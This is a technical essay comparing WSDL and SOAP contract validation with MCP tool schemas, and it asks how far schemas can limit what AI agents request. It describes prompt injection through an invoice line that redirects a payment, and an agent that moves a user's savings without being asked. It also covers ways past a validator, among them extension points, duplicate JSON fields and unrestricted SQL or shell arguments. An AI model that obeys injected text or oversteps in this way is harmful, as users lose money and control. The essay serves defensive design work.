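# Checking AI agents' tool calls against machine-readable contracts: what the WSDL model can and cannot limit

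## Web-service contracts and agent tool schemas

A web service is a program that other programs call over a network. For example, a travel agency's booking system can send a hotel's system two dates and a room type and get back a rate. The Web Services Description Language (WSDL) is a format for stating which requests a service accepts and what it returns, precisely enough for software to check. Such a machine-readable statement is called a contract. The provider, which runs the service, can use a program called a validator to check each request against the contract before acting on it, and refuse any request that does not fit.

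AI agents now make requests much like those sent to web services. An agent here is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls in a loop, reading each result before the next call. Its tools can read files, send mail or move money. Each tool has a typed schema for its arguments, often provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which applications discover and call tools. Software can therefore check an agent's request against a contract before executing it, as with WSDL. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, compares today's unreliable tool calls to the early years of web interfaces, when prose documentation was the only specification, and urges "strict, machine-enforceable contracts at the network edge". It is less clear how much such a contract can limit, because WSDL was developed for very different callers.

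### What a WSDL document contains

WSDL builds on XML, a text format that wraps each piece of data in named tags, as in `<amount_cents>12000</amount_cents>`. XML Schema sets limits on which tags may appear and what they may hold, which XML alone does not do. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, wrote in a draft primer that a schema's purpose is to define a class of XML documents, and used a purchase order as its example (W3C 2000). A program can check whether a document belongs to the class. Schema authors start from built-in types such as string, integer and date, and narrow them. For example, CODE Magazine's *Definitive XML Schema Simple Types* defines a dress size as an integer from 2 to 18.

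*Web Services Description Language (WSDL) 1.1* (Christensen, Curbera and colleagues, 2001) separates what a service does from how to reach it. The abstract part holds the data types, the messages made from them, and the operations, each of which names its input and output messages. A port type is a group of operations. The concrete part holds a network address and a binding, which ties the operations to a message format and a transport protocol. One port type can have several bindings. The 2007 version, WSDL 2.0, renames the port type an interface and drops the separate message definitions, but keeps the split.

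Here is a bank transfer in WSDL 1.1. The fragment leaves out the service's address and the prefix declarations, and shortens the transport identifier.

```xml
<definitions name="Payments" targetNamespace="urn:example-bank">
  <types>
    <xsd:schema targetNamespace="urn:example-bank"
                elementFormDefault="qualified">
      <xsd:simpleType name="AccountNumber">
        <xsd:restriction base="xsd:string">
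          <xsd:pattern value="[0-9]{8}"/>
        </xsd:restriction>
      </xsd:simpleType>
      <xsd:simpleType name="Cents">
        <xsd:restriction base="xsd:integer">
          <xsd:minInclusive value="1"/>
          <xsd:maxInclusive value="500000"/>
        </xsd:restriction>
      </xsd:simpleType>
      <xsd:element name="transfer">
        <xsd:complexType>
          <xsd:sequence>
            <xsd:element name="from_account" type="tns:AccountNumber"/>
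            <xsd:element name="to_account" type="tns:AccountNumber"/>
            <xsd:element name="amount_cents" type="tns:Cents"/>
          </xsd:sequence>
        </xsd:complexType>
      </xsd:element>
      <xsd:element name="transferResult" type="xsd:string"/>
    </xsd:schema>
  </types>

  <message name="TransferInput">
    <part name="body" element="tns:transfer"/>
  </message>
  <message name="TransferOutput">
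    <part name="body" element="tns:transferResult"/>
  </message>

  <portType name="PaymentsPortType">
    <operation name="Transfer">
      <input message="tns:TransferInput"/>
      <output message="tns:TransferOutput"/>
    </operation>
  </portType>

  <binding name="PaymentsBinding" type="tns:PaymentsPortType">
    <soap:binding style="document" transport="...soap/http"/>
    <operation name="Transfer">
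      <soap:operation soapAction="urn:example-bank:transfer"/>
      <input><soap:body use="literal"/></input>
      <output><soap:body use="literal"/></output>
    </operation>
  </binding>
</definitions>
```

An account number is exactly eight digits. An amount is a whole number of cents, from one cent to 5,000 dollars. A transfer consists of two account numbers and an amount, in that order, and the reply is a string. Everything from `binding` down specifies how the messages are delivered, which is in SOAP envelopes over HTTP.

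SOAP is a standard wrapper for XML messages. *SOAP Version 1.2 Part 0* (Mitra and Lafon, 2007) describes an envelope with an optional header and a mandatory body. The header carries control information, some of it for machines that handle the message on the way, and the body carries the application's data. A sender can mark a header block as mandatory. The machine responsible for that block must then process it according to its specification or reject the whole message with an error, which SOAP calls a fault. SOAP does not define what the data in the body means.

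A WSDL document is "inherently only a partial description of a service", as Booth and Liu (2007) write in *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) Version 2.0 Part 0*. Their example is a reservation service for a fictional hotel. Its schema declares the check-in and check-out as dates and the room type as a string, but it doesn't require the check-out to come after the check-in, so the service's own code has to check that. The purpose of the service, the meaning of its messages, constraints on their use and the order in which to invoke operations all go into documentation for human readers.

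### Writing the contract first

Contract-first development means designing the contract before the code that implements it. In contract-last development, a programmer writes the code and a tool generates the WSDL from it. Spring's *Why Contract First?*, from the manual of a Java toolkit for web services, argues for contract-first using the example of an airport code. XML Schema can restrict a string to exactly three capital letters, but when that type is converted to Java, it becomes an ordinary string without the restriction. A tool that generates WSDL from Java cannot restore a rule that was never in the Java type. In the bank's case, the contract would accept any text as an account number instead of only eight digits.

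Spring also objects that generated contracts are unstable. They can change whenever someone redeploys modified code or switches SOAP libraries, and every caller then has to adapt. Red Hat's *Introducing WSDL Contracts* also advises defining the service in WSDL and XML Schema before writing any code. Neither vendor offers measurements, but the airport code example supports the advice without them. A validator can enforce only what is in the contract, and writing the contract first means that someone deliberately decides what to include.

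### One transfer over SOAP

Suppose a small firm pays its bills with an accounting program, and the program uses the bank's service. Months ago a developer read the WSDL document and the bank's documentation and wrote code for the one operation. When the bookkeeper clicks to pay a plumber 120 dollars, that code fills in three values, wraps them in an envelope and posts it to the bank's address:

```xml
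<env:Envelope>
  <env:Body>
    <b:transfer>
      <b:from_account>40718823</b:from_account>
      <b:to_account>55120967</b:to_account>
      <b:amount_cents>12000</b:amount_cents>
    </b:transfer>
  </env:Body>
</env:Envelope>
```

The bank's software opens the envelope and finds a `transfer` element. If the bank runs a validator, it rejects a seven-digit account number, a missing payee or an amount of "120 dollars". These checks require no knowledge of banking. The bank's own code then looks up the accounts, checks the balance and moves the money. The accounting program receives a `transferResult` or a fault, and handles it with code the developer wrote months earlier.

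### The same transfer as an agent's tool call

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application in front of the user, such as a chat program; it runs the model, keeps the conversation and sends out the model's calls. Inside the host is a client for each connection, a component that exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server belongs to the provider, and executes the calls. MCP servers describe their tools in JSON, a text format of names and values in braces, and they describe the arguments in JSON Schema, the JSON counterpart of XML Schema. The bank's transfer looks like this:

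```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Transfer money from one of the customer's accounts to another account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
      "to_account":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500000 }
    },
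    "required": ["from_account", "to_account", "amount_cents"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

JSON Schema can set the same limits as XML Schema, but the author must take more care. An element in an XML Schema sequence must appear once unless the author makes it optional, and an undeclared element is an error. In JSON Schema, every property is optional until the author lists it under `required`, and undeclared properties pass until the author sets `additionalProperties` to false. An XML Schema pattern must match the whole value, while a JSON Schema pattern can match any part of it, so it needs `^` and `$` to anchor it to both ends. Someone who translates a contract by eye can easily make it looser. A proposal from the Model Context Protocol project, included in the protocol's July 2026 revision, opened tool schemas to alternatives, if/then rules and the rest of the 2020-12 version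 of JSON Schema.

The cycle of a call, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays it out, begins with a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its tool definitions, and may show fewer of them to a caller whose credentials permit less. The host puts the definitions in front of the model together with what the user typed, say "pay the plumber's invoice in my documents folder". The model first calls a tool that reads files and gets back the text of the invoice. Then it writes a transfer, which the client sends on (this example omits the metadata, such as the protocol version, that every request must carry):

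```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "transfer",
    "arguments": {
      "from_account": "40718823",
      "to_account": "55120967",
      "amount_cents": 12000
    }
  }
}
```

The specification requires the server to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, but a host cannot tell from the tool list whether a given server does so. If the call goes through, the server returns a result containing text, structured data, or both, and a flag that marks errors. The host passes the result to the model, which either issues another call or answers the user. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

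Two features of the design limit what the bank can know when it decides. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of the opening handshake and of sessions. Each request now arrives on its own, so a server that needs to connect one call with another has to issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the bank receives three arguments and some credentials without seeing the user's sentence or the invoice.

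### How far the two systems match

Polleres, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services*, compare the web-service standards with MCP and Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents. They find the ideas behind the newer protocols "not fundamentally new". Both generations pass messages or call remote procedures. Both also describe a service by the format of its inputs and outputs plus some text about what it does, though the paper calls this similarity a rough one. One could add a small parallel in how they describe behaviour. A WSDL 2.0 author can mark an operation as safe, meaning that calling it does not commit the caller to anything, such as a purchase. MCP has optional annotations on a tool's behaviour, which clients must distrust unless they trust the server.

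The differences that Polleres and colleagues describe are mostly in how tools are found and in who orders the calls and translates between formats. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public registries for web services but seem to have shut them down before 2010. MCP hosts generally work from a fixed set of tools, and trusted registries are at an early stage. In the older systems, a developer scripted the order of the calls and hard-coded the translation between one service's format and another's. The model now does both at run time. They consider this a real advance in automation, but one that reduces transparency and control, because nobody can easily inspect why a model picked one of several similar tools or called them in a certain order.

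Their sharpest criticism is that a tool's natural-language description does not specify exactly what the tool does, and the schema does not supply the missing detail. For example, "Transfer money from one of the customer's accounts to another account" leaves open whether the money moves at once or overnight, and whether a second call after a timeout transfers it again. Polleres has a stake in the comparison, having co-authored one of the research languages of the 2000s that tried to put such meaning into formal descriptions. The paper is a five-page companion to a talk and reports no experiment. It cites the June 2025 revision of MCP, but the July 2026 revision still leaves a tool's description as free text, so the criticism still applies.

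This is only partly a criticism of MCP, because WSDL also left these matters to prose. But the developer of the accounting program could find the gap in the bank's documentation, write to the bank, try the call on a test account, and settle the matter once. A model has to settle it again in each conversation and may reach a different answer.

### A caller that reads the contract itself

*Web Services Architecture* (Booth, Haas and colleagues, 2004) uses "agent" to mean any piece of software that sends and receives messages on behalf of people. W3C's *Web Services*, a later set of slides explaining that architecture, lists two tasks left to humans: agreeing on the description and its meaning, and creating the software on both sides. According to W3C's *The Process of Engaging a Web Service*, a draft of the same architecture, the agreed description and meaning can be "input to, or embodied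 in" the agents.

With WSDL, a developer usually read the contract and wrote code based on it, and that code made the same kind of request each time with different values. Polleres and colleagues likewise conclude that the web-service standards served human developers and gave automatic agents little support. A language model takes the contract as input at run time and then selects an operation and its arguments.

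The bank's schema permits a transfer of up to 5,000 dollars from any eight-digit account to any other, at any hour, as many times as the caller likes. This does no harm when the caller is the accounting program, because nobody wrote code for it to make most of those transfers. An agent can make any of them, so the validator, which mainly caught programming mistakes and outdated clients before, now also helps limit what the caller does.

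### Valid, authorised, wanted

Booth and colleagues already recognized that a well-formed request can be a bad one. A service that withdraws from an account and one that deposits into it may take messages of identical types, with "dramatically different effects". In another example, the provider receives a transfer request with correct types and correctly interprets it as a transfer, but cannot tell whether the transfer is warranted without knowing how the party behind the request relates to the account. They add that checking the caller's identity is not enough once people delegate authority to others. Users delegate authority in this way when they have an agent act for them.

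Three questions about a call therefore need separate answers. Is it valid, that is, does it fit the tool schema? Is it authorised, so that the provider's rules on permissions and on the current state of things allow it as well? And is it wanted: does it serve what the user asked for? With the plumber's invoice, the answers come apart like this:

| The agent's call | Valid | Authorised | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
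| Pays the plumber, with the amount written as "120 dollars" | No | No | Yes |
| Pays the plumber from an account that holds 50 dollars | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pays the plumber from another customer's account | Yes | No | No |
| Pays 120 dollars from the user's account to a fraudster | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pays the plumber 120 dollars from the user's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking whether a call is valid requires only the schema and the call itself. Checking whether it is authorised also requires the bank's records, and checking whether the user wanted it requires the user's request, which stays with the host.

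Bad calls can come from model error. The model might misread a digit, send 120 instead of 12000, or swap the two account numbers, which pass the schema in either order because they have the same type. Bad calls can also come from prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material the agent reads as if it were an instruction. For example, the invoice might contain a line telling the reader to send the payment to a different account. The accounting program would only store that line as text, since none of its code treats an invoice as instructions. But a language model receives the user's request and the invoice as text through the same channel, and may act on either.

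The model may also do something the user did not ask for, even without an attacker or a misreading. After paying the plumber, it might move the user's savings into the current account to cover next month's bills. Like the payment to the fraudster, that call contains two eight-digit account numbers and an integer within range, so the bank's validator accepts it.

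## What checking requests against the contract did for web services

The bank can reject a seven-digit account number automatically only if it runs a validator, which WSDL does not require. W3C's *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) Version 2.0 Part 1* (2007) sets conformance criteria for WSDL documents, which must fit the schema of the WSDL language and meet some further rules. It describes such a document as "an assertion that the described service fully implements and conforms to" what the document describes. The natural reading is that a bank which publishes the transfer contract promises to handle transfers that fit it, but does not promise to refuse other transfers.

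W3C's *SOAP Version 1.2 Part 1* (2007) also does not require schema validation, even for SOAP's own elements, such as the envelope, and it lets each application decide how to validate the data inside. Mendelsohn (2000), one of the specification's editors, had told a developer in *SOAP and Schema*, a message to a W3C mailing list, that SOAP does not require automatic validation of messages and that implementations could offer it as "a layered service".

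Contract-first development also doesn't ensure that incoming requests are checked against the contract. It determines what the contract contains, but the checking depends on a setting in the provider's software. A bank can write its schema carefully, generate its Java classes from it and never use it again. The eight-digit rule is then lost, as the airport-code rule was in Spring's example, and the bank's code receives a seven-digit account number as an ordinary string.

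### What the toolkits did by default

Developers usually received SOAP messages through a toolkit, so the toolkit's default setting probably determined whether many services checked messages against the schema. Apache CXF, a Java toolkit, leaves schema validation off by default "for performance reasons". Its documentation is undated, but the annotation that turns validation on dates from version 2.3. Talend's *org.apache.cxf.annotations.SchemaValidation (since 2.3)*, an undated copy of the same passage in a guide to Talend's own software, states that turning validation on makes mismatches with the schema easier to find. That is a reason to use validation for debugging, and the passage does not mention security.

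WSRF, another Apache Java toolkit that has since been retired, had the opposite default. According to *Schema Validation*, an undated page from Apache's developer guide, WSRF validated all requests unless the operator turned this off for speed, and it answered invalid requests with a detailed description of the error. It checked only the schema types whose compiled classes the server could find, so a deployment missing some of those classes could lose part of the check without anyone noticing.

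Spring's 4.0 reference manual (copyright 2005–2020) describes validation as an interceptor, which is code that runs before the service's own code and can stop a request. The developer has to add it, and Spring's sample configuration validates responses but not requests. TIBCO's *Runtime Behavior*, undated documentation for version 3.4.0 of a commercial product, describes a validation option on each SOAP binding. When the option is on, the software answers an invalid request with a fault and does not process it further. On the calling side, the same option stops an invalid request before it is sent.

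Whether a service validates requests by default can also change when the software it runs on changes. In May 2012 a developer wrote in *@SchemaValidation not being performed*, a post to a JBoss mailing list, that validation had worked in version 4.2.3 of that Java server but not in 7.1.1. The developer suspected that the newer version's use of CXF was to blame. In a June 2016 tutorial by the software company codecentric, CXF combined with another framework, Spring Boot, validated requests without any configuration, although CXF's own documentation suggests it would not. The tutorial demonstrates this by sending the service an invalid request. Anyone who depends on a validator should run the same test, and repeat it after each upgrade.

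The same test is the only way a host can find out whether an MCP server does the validation the protocol requires.

### The argument for accepting imperfect requests

Besides speed, another reason to leave validation off was that it could make a service too strict. Spring warns that validating requests makes a service "very strict", when usually it only needs to get enough information from the request to do its work. It cites Postel's Law, a principle from the specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols: be conservative in what you do and liberal in what you accept from others. INNOQ's *Web Services and Postel's Law* (2005) had already applied the principle to SOAP messages and schemas, arguing that a receiver should accept any message it can somehow work with.

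This advice is reasonable when the caller is the accounting program. The bank and its customers upgrade at different times, so an old client may send an element that is no longer used, and the bank would gain nothing by refusing that client's payments.

Postel's Law, which tells servers to be liberal in what they accept, is worse advice when the caller is an agent. Suppose the user asks to pay the plumber on the 20th, and the model adds a field, `execute_on`, that the bank's tool doesn't have. A liberal server reads the two account numbers and the amount, ignores the extra field, pays today and reports success. A strict server returns an error, and the model has to look for another way or tell the user that it can't schedule payments. A developer would probably have caught this mistake in testing, but the model makes it during a real payment. Postel's Law works when the ignored part of a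 message doesn't matter, and a provider has little reason to assume that when the caller composes each request afresh.

### Oversized requests

The clearest early case for strict checking came from work on denial of service, in which an attacker makes a service unavailable to everyone else. In *Protecting Web Services from DoS Attacks by SOAP Message Validation* (2006), Gruschka and Luttenberger point out that XML makes such attacks easy. Many servers load the whole message into memory as a tree, which takes up much more space than the message itself. An attacker can so exhaust a server with a few very long or deeply nested messages, without flooding its network connection.

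Long lists are a particular weakness of contract checking. XML Schema lets a contract's author limit how often an element may repeat, but Gruschka and Luttenberger found that authors nearly always wrote "unbounded". Toolkits that generated the WSDL from code did so automatically for every array. The two researchers sent messages with very long lists to services built on Microsoft's .NET and on Axis, an Apache toolkit, and easily caused deadlocks and crashes. An unbounded list permits such messages, so a validator that used the published contract unchanged would have let them through.

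Their answer was a system called CheckWay, which has two parts. A compiler reads the service's WSDL and follows its references from the network address to the binding, the port type, the operations, the messages and finally the data types. From these it writes an XML Schema for the complete SOAP envelope, in which the body may hold only what the operations declare. It then hardens the schema, which means tightening it beyond what the WSDL required:

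- It replaces "unbounded" with a number, such as 1,000.
- It gives a maximum length to strings that have none.
- It removes operations that nobody should call from the internet. (This is not a permission rule, since it treats all outside callers alike.)

The second part is a gateway that sits in front of the server, checks every message against the hardened schema, and forwards only those that fit. CheckWay also publishes the tightened WSDL, so honest clients can see the new limits. Someone who knows the application still has to choose those limits, because no maximum suits every service. A cap on total message size would be simpler, and an ordinary firewall could enforce it, but it could block many legitimate messages. The cap would have to be low because a message takes up so much more memory than its length.

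Gruschka and Luttenberger measured how long validation took as they raised the maximum list length in a simple schema. They compared their own validator, CheckWay, with Xerces, an existing XML parser. CheckWay's time grew in proportion to the limit, while they describe the growth for Xerces as exponential. Xerces needed two seconds on a 2 GHz machine at a limit of 1,000, and ran out of memory above about 7,500. So an operator who sensibly replaced "unbounded" with a number could have made the validator itself the weak point. CheckWay avoids this by reading the message piece by piece, with memory use that depends only on the schema, and it stops at the first violation. It still holds back the whole message until the check is complete, because a security gateway should not forward part of a message it may still reject.

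The paper reports the crashes and the timings, but no trial of the same attacks with the gateway in place. The missing trial matters little for long lists and long strings, because a list of a million entries violates a schema that allows 1,000, and the timings indicate that a purpose-built validator can check this quickly enough to be practical. The schema limits the size of each message, but it does not limit how many valid messages a caller sends.

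### Signed requests and open schemas

By 2011 many people also recommended schema validation as protection against signature wrapping, an attack on signed SOAP messages. That year, Jensen, Meyer and colleagues asked in *On the Effectiveness of XML Schema Validation* whether validation was enough.

A sender signs part of a message so that the receiver can check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. The signature sits in the SOAP header and refers to the signed part by an identifier. The receiver's security code follows the identifier and verifies that part, then the business code takes the request from the message body and executes it. Because these steps are independent, an attacker who has captured a signed message can rearrange it so that the security code verifies the intact original while the business code executes a request the attacker wrote. In an example from Jensen and colleagues,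 the security code approves a genuine signed order to delete a user, but the business code executes an order that makes the user an administrator.

In 2009 Gruschka and another colleague, Lo Iacono, used this attack successfully against Amazon's EC2 cloud service. Schema validation would have stopped that version, because it relied on a second body and the SOAP schema allows only one.

Other versions of the attack pass validation because of how the standard schemas are written. SOAP's designers could not know which headers people would later need for security, addressing or logging, so the header schema allows any number of elements from any vocabulary. XML Schema calls such a declaration `any`, and Jensen and colleagues call the place where it appears an extension point. The header's extension point is also marked "lax", which means the validator checks the contents only if it can obtain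 a schema for them. Content from an unknown vocabulary therefore passes unchecked, so an attacker can keep the original signed part inside it.

The researchers closed every extension point in the schemas that define a typical signed SOAP request, including those for the envelope, the security header, the signature and the addressing headers. Some were easy to close. The signature format has a container for arbitrary signed content, but the security standard for SOAP requires the signed part to be outside the signature, so ordinary messages never use the container and the researchers could require it to be empty. The SOAP header took more work because services do use its extension point. Instead of allowing any element there, the researchers allowed only the security block and seven addressing headers.

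Closing the schema makes it less flexible. If a company starts adding a logging header to its messages, the validator rejects them all until someone writes an equally strict schema for that header and adds it to the list. A single opening left anywhere in the set of schemas makes the attack possible again.

Validating against the hardened schemas was also very slow. In a test with one generated message, processing took 1,252 milliseconds without validation, 4,301 with the standard schemas and 52,001 with the hardened ones, which is about 42 times the time without validation. The researchers think the likely cause was comparing names at every level of the document, and they call the timings the strongest argument against using the hardened schema on busy servers. The figures may reflect the validator as much as the schema, since two validators doing the same job took very different times in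 the CheckWay tests.

Jensen and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much protection a hardened schema gives. In their abstract, they say it can fend off the attack, but in their conclusion, they say that validation alone cannot guarantee this. They report no trial of attack messages against the hardened schema. The more cautious claim seems right, because a closed schema removes places to hide the signed part, but the security code and the business code still look for the request separately.

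### The same weaknesses in tool calls

The performance argument against checking requests, at least, mostly doesn't apply to agents. A transfer call has three short fields, and the model usually takes far longer to write it than a validator takes to check it.

Lists with no length limit are also a risk in agents' tool calls, and the stakes are higher. Suppose the bank adds a batch tool that takes a list of transfers and limits each one to 5,000 dollars, but does not limit the length of the list. One valid call with 200 entries then moves a million dollars. In 2006 an attacker could use such a list to exhaust a server's memory, whereas an agent could use one to empty an account while the server kept running normally.

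Tool schemas also have extension points, such as a free-form `options` object or any object that the author has not closed to unknown fields. Validation does not check what arrives in those places. If the bank's code reads that data anyway, the agent can use it to get around the limits on the other fields.

Even without signatures, one program can check something different from what another processes. Gruschka and Luttenberger note that a SOAP request over HTTP can name its operation in both an HTTP header and the message body. They advise gateways to ignore the header because it is only a hint. But Spring lets developers use that header to choose which code to run. If a service does this behind a gateway that checks the body, the gateway can approve one operation while the service runs another.

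Duplicate fields cause a similar problem in JSON. If a call contains `amount_cents` twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. A validator could approve 12,000 while the payment code, using a different parser, sends 450,000. The remedy is to parse the call once, check the resulting values, and pass those values to the payment code instead of the original text.

That remedy does not help when an argument contains a small program. If a tool accepts a database query as a string, the validator confirms only that it is a string, and the database then executes whatever it contains. The provider can make validation cover what the database executes only by checking the query itself or by replacing the string with typed arguments that cannot contain a query.

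## Writing a tool schema that narrows what an agent can request

*JSON Schema* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines a schema as a list of rules that describe a set of values. The largest possible set contains every well-formed input, and the smallest contains nothing. Someone writing a schema who thinks of it as a set can ask how many calls it contains and which of them would do the most damage.

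The bank's transfer tool takes two eight-digit account numbers and an amount from 1 to 500,000 cents, which allows 10⁸ × 10⁸ × 500,000 = 5 × 10²¹ different calls. An agent that pays household bills needs very few of them.

### A transfer tool with 2,500 valid calls

Suppose the user has five regular payees and never owes any of them more than 500 dollars at a time. The bank could offer a narrower tool:

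```json
{
  "name": "pay_bill",
  "description": "Pay one of the customer's saved payees from the customer's current account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["plumber", "landlord", "electricity", "water", "school"]
      },
      "amount_dollars": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500 }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount_dollars"],
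    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The paying account is no longer an argument, because the bank's server fills it in. Each change to the original tool reduces the number of valid calls:

| Change | Valid calls left | Largest payment in one call |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original tool) | 5 × 10²¹ | $5,000 |
| The server fills in the paying account | 5 × 10¹³ | $5,000 |
| The payee must be one of five | 2,500,000 | $5,000 |
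| The limit drops to $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| Amounts must be whole dollars | 2,500 | $500 |

Allowing fewer calls does not always make a tool safer. The whole-dollar rule removes 99 percent of the remaining calls, but it hardly protects the user because the largest payment stays the same. The rule also stops the tool from paying a bill of $120.50, and a model that rounds the amount up to 121 makes a valid call for the wrong sum.

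The list of payees matters much more. If the plumber's invoice contains an instruction to send the money to a different account, no valid call to this tool can carry it out. That protection holds only if the agent can't change the list. If the bank also offers an `add_payee` tool, the agent can add the fraudster and then pay them, using two valid calls.

Even the narrowest version of the schema does not limit the total an agent can move. The validator checks each call separately, so twenty calls of 500 dollars can move 10,000 dollars. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits over several calls as one of the two main unsolved problems in the area.

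A list of allowed values also prevents mistakes that involve no attacker. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, tested this with tools that query simulated factories. The model, Qwen3-32B, received 72 ordinary questions such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?" When the station argument was a free string, the model invented an identifier in 31 of the 72 calls. For example, it wrote "BOND-1" for station S4. Queries with invented identifiers returned no rows, which the agent interpreted as no failures. When the schema listed the valid identifiers, the model invented none.

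The two versions also differed in how much background information came with each identifier, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the list. Chethan thinks the list alone would have removed most of the errors. That is plausible, since the list excludes "BOND-1" by definition. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent (the text includes 27 empty results among the 31 inventions, while the results table lists them separately), and most of the lists had only six entries. Still, as the paper warns, a wrong identifier in a free string can produce an answer that looks like good news.

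### The devices, and what MCP gained in July 2026

JSON Schema has a keyword for each of the usual ways to shrink the set:

| Device | Keyword | A call it rejects | New at the top level of an MCP schema in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field | `required` | A payment with no amount | No |
| Enumeration | `enum` | A payee who is not on the list | No (applies to one argument) |
| Numeric bounds | `minimum`, `maximum` | A payment of 501 dollars | No (applies to one argument) |
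| Pattern | `pattern` | A seven-digit account number | No (applies to one argument) |
| Refusal of unknown fields | `additionalProperties` | A payment with an extra `execute_on` | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Exclusive alternatives | `oneOf` | A payee's name together with an account number | Yes |
| Conditional requirement | `if`, `then`, `else` | A scheduled payment with no date | Yes |

MCP now allows any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12 in a tool's input schema, provided that the top level is still an object. According to *SEP-2106* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), the proposal behind this change, the earlier definition had only three top-level fields: `type`, `properties` and `required`. The schema for a single argument could already be any object, so it could list allowed values or set bounds, but there was nowhere to put a rule connecting one argument with another. The Agentic AI Foundation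 reports that complex conditional rules therefore often stayed in tool descriptions or in the application's own checks.

A conditional rule would help the user who wants to pay the plumber on the 20th. Suppose the bank adds a required `timing` argument, which is either "now" or "scheduled", and an optional date called `execute_on`. This addition connects them:

```json
"if":   { "properties": { "timing": { "const": "scheduled" } } },
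"then": { "required": ["execute_on"] },
"else": { "properties": { "execute_on": false } }
```

The schema now requires a date for a scheduled payment and forbids one for an immediate payment. Without the `else` line, an agent could request an immediate payment and also give the 20th as the date, and the bank's code would have no reliable way to determine which one the user meant.

These keywords are easy to get slightly wrong. McBride and Hungerford give the example of a tool that finds a resource by `id` or by `name`, using `oneOf` with two alternatives, one requiring `id` and the other requiring `name`. A call with both fields normally fails, because it matches both alternatives and `oneOf` allows only one match. But a call with a valid `id` and an empty `name` passes, because the second alternative requires a name of at least one character and so only the first one matches. To prevent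 this, each alternative has to forbid the other's field.

*Master JSON Schema's Subtleties*, an article for interface designers, points out that `minimum` constrains only values that are numbers and does not require a value to be one. The same is true of `maximum`, so if the bank's schema omits `"type": "integer"`, the string "900" passes a limit of 500. If the payment code then converts strings to numbers, it pays 900 dollars.

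A schema can be well-formed and still accept almost anything. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from part of the public MCP registry and managed to start 195 of them. None of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers had a malformed schema. But `{"type": "object"}` is also well-formed, and it accepts any object with any fields. The Model Context Protocol recommends adding `additionalProperties: false` even for a tool with no arguments.

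Software support for the new keywords was still uneven when Hungerford (2026), in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, gave six demonstration tools to 24 models, usually with 20 trials per combination. Anthropic's interface and an older one from OpenAI rejected any schema with `oneOf` at the top level, so the model never received the tool. Two Qwen models received the tool but filled in its input wrongly every time. MCP's TypeScript and Python toolkits also checked 2020-12 schemas faithfully only after the developer added a suitable validator. An author who needs two exclusive alternatives can avoid the problem by publishing a separate tool for each.

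### Free text and general-purpose tools

All of these schema restrictions stop working when an argument is itself a set of instructions. The Model Context Protocol specification has an example tool called `execute_sql`, which requires a region and a query but accepts any string as the query. A query that deletes every customer is therefore as valid under the schema as one that reads a single customer's balance.

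A pattern that requires the query to begin with `SELECT`, the SQL word for reading data, adds little protection because it checks only the query's text, not what the query does. Some databases run several statements from one string, so a deletion can follow the `SELECT` statement, and a `SELECT` can itself call functions that change data. Even a query that only reads can fetch the whole customer table.

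Shell tools, which run a command on a computer, have the same weakness. An argument called `command` that takes any string lets the agent request anything the operating system allows the tool's process to do. Listing the permitted programs helps only somewhat, because many programs can do very different things. The Unix program `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it also removes them. A tool that runs Python code is at least as broad. The effective limits on such tools are those of the account or isolated environment in which the program runs.

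*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,856 tools from 100 popular MCP servers. It found that 7.1 percent access databases and 5.0 percent run terminal commands. It also examined 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers. In 81 percent of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation.

One of these was in Markdownify, a server with a tool that converts web pages to plain text. The schema described the page's address only as a string, and the code checked only that it was not empty, so an attacker could get the agent to fetch pages from inside the server's own network. A pattern in the schema could have required the address to begin with `https://`, but it could not have excluded every name that leads to an internal machine, because that depends on the network's address records. The maintainers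 added checks for this in code, and a user later pointed out that the checks were incomplete.

Shi and colleagues propose putting security warnings into the tool descriptions and having the model review its own calls. In their tests, this cut the success rate of 792 malicious prompts to 0.13 percent. This large reduction comes from changing which calls the model makes. The validator still accepts every call it accepted before, so the provider has no protection if a model makes a harmful call despite the warning.

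General-purpose tools are popular because a coding agent with a shell can handle tasks that nobody wrote a tool for, and a database analyst can ask questions that no developer anticipated. But one such tool can undermine the limits in the others, because an agent can request anything that any of its tools allows. If `execute_sql` reaches the bank's payments database, the agent can use it to bypass the 500-dollar limit in `pay_bill`.

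### Many narrow tools or one broad tool

The bank could offer separate tools for paying a bill, checking a balance and listing past payments, or a single `banking` tool with an `action` argument and conditional rules for the other arguments. With enough care, both designs can define the same operations. But separate tools are easier to read and check, and the bank can leave one out of the list for callers who lack permission.

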